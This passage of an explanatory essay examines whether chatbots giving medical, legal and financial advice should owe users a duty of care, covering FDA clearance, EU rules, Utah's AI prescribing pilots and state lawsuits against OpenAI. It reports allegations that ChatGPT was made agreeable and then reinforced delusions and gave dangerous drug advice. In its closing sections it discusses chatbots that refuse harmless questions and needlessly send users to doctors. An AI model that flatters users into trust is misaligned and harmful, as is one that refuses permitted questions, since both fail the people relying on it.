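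Because the test depends on the maker's intention, a company can keep its chatbot classed as an information product partly by stating that it isn't for diagnosis, even if many people use it that way. UpDoc instead obtained FDA clearance, which it announced in June 2026, for a product that talks to patients between appointments and adjusts their medication within limits set by their clinician. Manatt Health describes it as the first clearance for a product with a patient-facing LLM.

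The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024. It places strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, assesses creditworthiness or prices life and health insurance. A general chatbot that answers a question about symptoms or pensions isn't on the high-risk list. The Act's main requirement towards the chatbot's users is to make clear that they are dealing with AI. Under the original timetable, this requirement would apply from 2 August 2026.

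The high-risk rules were due to take effect on the same date, but the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for products such as medical devices. By May 2026, negotiators had reached a political agreement to amend the Act, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026).

A new EU directive on product liability matters more to someone who has already been harmed. It covers software, including AI, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a tenant who wrongly gave up a deposit. According to its preamble, information is not a product. Courts will therefore have to decide whether a wrong dose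 from a chatbot is a software defect or bad information.

Financial regulators mostly apply their existing rules to the firms they supervise, whatever software those firms use, as FINRA and ESMA both reminded firms in 2024. A bank is therefore still responsible for an unsuitable recommendation made by its chatbot. The position is less clear for general chatbots. US law exempts genuine publications that give all their readers the same investment advice, but that exemption fits poorly when a chatbot tells one person whether to sell their employer's shares. In Britain, people who follow a general chatbot's investment advice have no access to the financial ombudsman.

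### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes similar allegations in a suit Florida filed on 1 June.

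The Iowa petition cites parents who say that ChatGPT told their teenage son a combination of drugs was safe, and that he died after taking it. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that the parents' lawsuit is one of several private suits the state relies on. No court has yet tested these allegations.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into its product, including parental controls and break reminders. It said that "no system can be perfect" but that it would keep working with experts on further safeguards. It also wants states to make policy for the whole industry rather than for one company. The reply addresses the claims about children more directly than the claim about medical advice, which also affects adults.

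The states are suing under consumer protection law, so their case depends largely on whether OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety. They could win without any court deciding that a chatbot owes its users a doctor's duty of care. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. Such an order could lead to new safeguards even if legislatures pass no new laws.

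### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah lets some companies use AI for work that normally requires a licence, but keeps a licensed person responsible. In a one-year pilot that began in October 2026, an app from Nolla Health can prescribe acne creams and gels to adults who have not seen a doctor. Physician review loosens in three stages, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026):

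1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For the next stage, covering 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter early stages, in which two physicians approve every prescription. The pilot advances only if the physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has stopped every case it was supposed to pass to a human.

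These numbers are reasonable for acne but would not be enough for riskier drugs. If physicians find no serious errors in 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 3%, because a 3% rate has a 5% chance of producing none in 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If they find none in 500, the true rate could still be about 0.6%. That may be tolerable for a cream that can irritate the skin, but not for a blood thinner.

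The company's responsibilities are closer to a doctor's than to an ordinary chatbot maker's. Each prescription goes out under a named physician's licence. The company must have malpractice insurance or cover the risk itself, and its terms can't broadly disclaim liability. Patients keep their right to sue. The AI can't prescribe pills or treat minors, pregnant women or severe acne. Patients can ask for a free consultation with a human at any time.

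Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical board wrote a letter asking the state to suspend its earlier pilot, in which a company called Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. They complained that nobody had consulted them before it began. In its reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, but promised to consult the board in future. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

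The state later tightened one of Doctronic's conditions. Originally, the company could ask for lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, so physicians would have checked only five prescriptions for a group of drugs that made up 2% of them. The company must now reach 250 prescriptions for each group separately.

It is still unclear how the acne pilot fits with federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the app is a medical device that needed FDA review. Utah responds to such concerns by saying that its agreements don't change the FDA's authority, but that doesn't settle whether Nolla's app needed approval.

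### The case for a duty

Professional duties exist largely because clients can't judge the advice they get, and the evidence suggests that chatbot users can't either. In tests, people could not reliably spot inaccurate medical answers, and in ordinary searches they rarely opened the sources. The lawyer Brenda Leong argues in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* that users bear some responsibility too, saying of the chatbot, "It's definitely not your lawyer, your doctor, or your financial adviser." That is fair when a user ignores a clear warning, but much less fair when the answer omits a symptom the user had never heard of.

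Chatbots apply information to a person's own circumstances, as advisers do. This is a better reason to treat them differently from health websites than the difficulty of checking their answers. People can't easily check a health website either, and its publisher usually owes them no duty.

Supporters of legal duties also point to scale. If only one in 100,000 of the 230 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week got a dangerous answer, that would be 2,300 people a week, more than most doctors have as patients. But errors repeat less consistently than this argument implies, because a small change in wording can change the advice. Scale also helps, since one correction can reach millions of people and a company can spot a pattern of complaints that no single doctor would see.

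The third argument is that makers can prevent errors most cheaply. American judges sometimes assess precautions with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss from that accident.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot gets a million questions a year about a drug that is dangerous for people with weak kidneys. Asking each person about their kidneys would prevent five injuries costing $200,000 each, so P × L is $1 per question. A careful maker would have the chatbot ask if doing so cost less than $1, including the user's time. If each user instead spent ten minutes studying the leaflet, the cost would be $2.50 per user, with their time valued at $15 an hour.

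There is some evidence that makers have this control. Some chatbots linked to sellers of stem-cell treatments far more often than others did, which is hard to explain except by differences in design. But makers can't easily prevent every error. Most of the severe errors doctors found were omissions, and automatic checkers remove good statements along with bad ones. A follow-up question about kidney problems also doesn't help someone who doesn't know they have one.

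### The case against a duty

Many people who ask a chatbot have no professional to ask. About one in three Americans live in a "health-care desert", according to ASCO AI in Oncology, which gives no source for the figure. Nolla's app starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). That is far less than most uninsured patients would pay for a visit. In the NOHARM study, following AI advice was much safer than doing nothing.

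However, those cases came from doctors who knew what to ask. When members of the public used chatbots in 2024, they chose the right level of care no more often than people who mostly used web search. This weakens the argument about access, because people lose little when a chatbot that is no better than a search refuses to answer. If newer models are much better, people lose more from refusals, but it is also harder to argue that chatbots are only a kind of search engine and should have the same duties. People without a doctor also have the most to lose from a wrong answer, because nobody else will catch it.

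A stronger objection is that liability could make companies refuse too much. Suppose that a right answer is worth $10 to the user, a wrong one does $500 of harm, and one answer in 100 is wrong:

value to users of 100 answers = (99 × $10) − $500 = $490

If the company earns 10 cents per answer and has to pay for all the harm, its own result is very different:

company's result = (100 × $0.10) − $500 = −$490

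An AI company with a legal duty for high-stakes answers would refuse to answer such questions, although people are better off when it answers them. It could instead charge more, as doctors do, but that would shut out some of the people the free product helps.

This problem is most serious under strict liability, where the company pays even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, it pays only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, so a careful company could keep answering most questions. It would still face legal costs and the risk of a wrong judgment.

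No American state has passed a liability law of this kind, so there is no direct evidence on how companies would respond. Even without such a law, chatbots already refuse some harmless questions and send many people to a doctor unnecessarily. A duty that punished wrong answers but ignored unhelpful ones would probably make this worse. A court could also treat a needless refusal as a failure of care, but a user would find it much harder to prove harm from a refusal than from a wrong answer.

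Finally, rules can outlast the models they were written for. Utah relaxes rules partly because most of them predate the technology and can block a useful product for reasons unrelated to the danger they were meant to prevent. For example, a hypothetical 2022 law requiring every health answer to recommend a doctor might have made sense for GPT-3.5 but might be a nuisance now.

Colorado and the EU both revised major AI laws before the main provisions took effect. Colorado's legislature acted under pressure from the governor, the White House and a lawsuit by xAI, and nobody had shown that better models made the law unnecessary, so its revision doesn't prove that such laws age quickly. Detailed instructions are more likely to become outdated than a general duty of reasonable care, because under a general duty a court can ask what a careful developer would do with the tools available at the time.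 Utah addresses this risk by limiting its pilots to 12 months, with at most two extensions.

### Whether one rule fits all three fields

The case for preventing mistakes, rather than compensating for them afterward, is strongest in medicine, because money can't undo a stroke or a death. FDA review follows this reasoning, as does Utah's approach, which requires more evidence when a wrong answer could do harm that is more serious or harder to reverse. Refusals are also riskiest in medicine, since a chatbot that declines to discuss chest pain may delay an ambulance.

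In law, a narrower duty to check that cited cases exist might achieve a good deal. Companies can do this automatically, and courts already penalise people who file fake cases. Advice that never reaches a court is a harder problem, because the answer may depend on the state, the date and the wording of a lease. Some of these mistakes are also hard to reverse. An immigrant who misses an appeal deadline because of a chatbot's advice may have to leave the country.

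Compensation can in principle reverse most financial losses, so access to an ombudsman or an insured adviser might help savers more than a ban on certain answers. Loyalty to the saver also matters more in finance, because a chatbot whose maker earned a commission on the funds it recommended could give bad advice even if every statement in it were accurate. Compensation would be hard to win, though, because few savers could prove that a chatbot's answer, and not the market, caused their loss.

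The stakes also vary widely within each field. A wrong answer about acne cream usually means a few weeks of irritated skin, while a missed warning about a blood clot can kill. A single rule for "medical advice" would treat the two alike. The FDA and Utah both instead sort products by what they do and how much damage a mistake could cause, but this approach is difficult to apply to a general chatbot, which may be asked about acne and blood clots in the same conversation.
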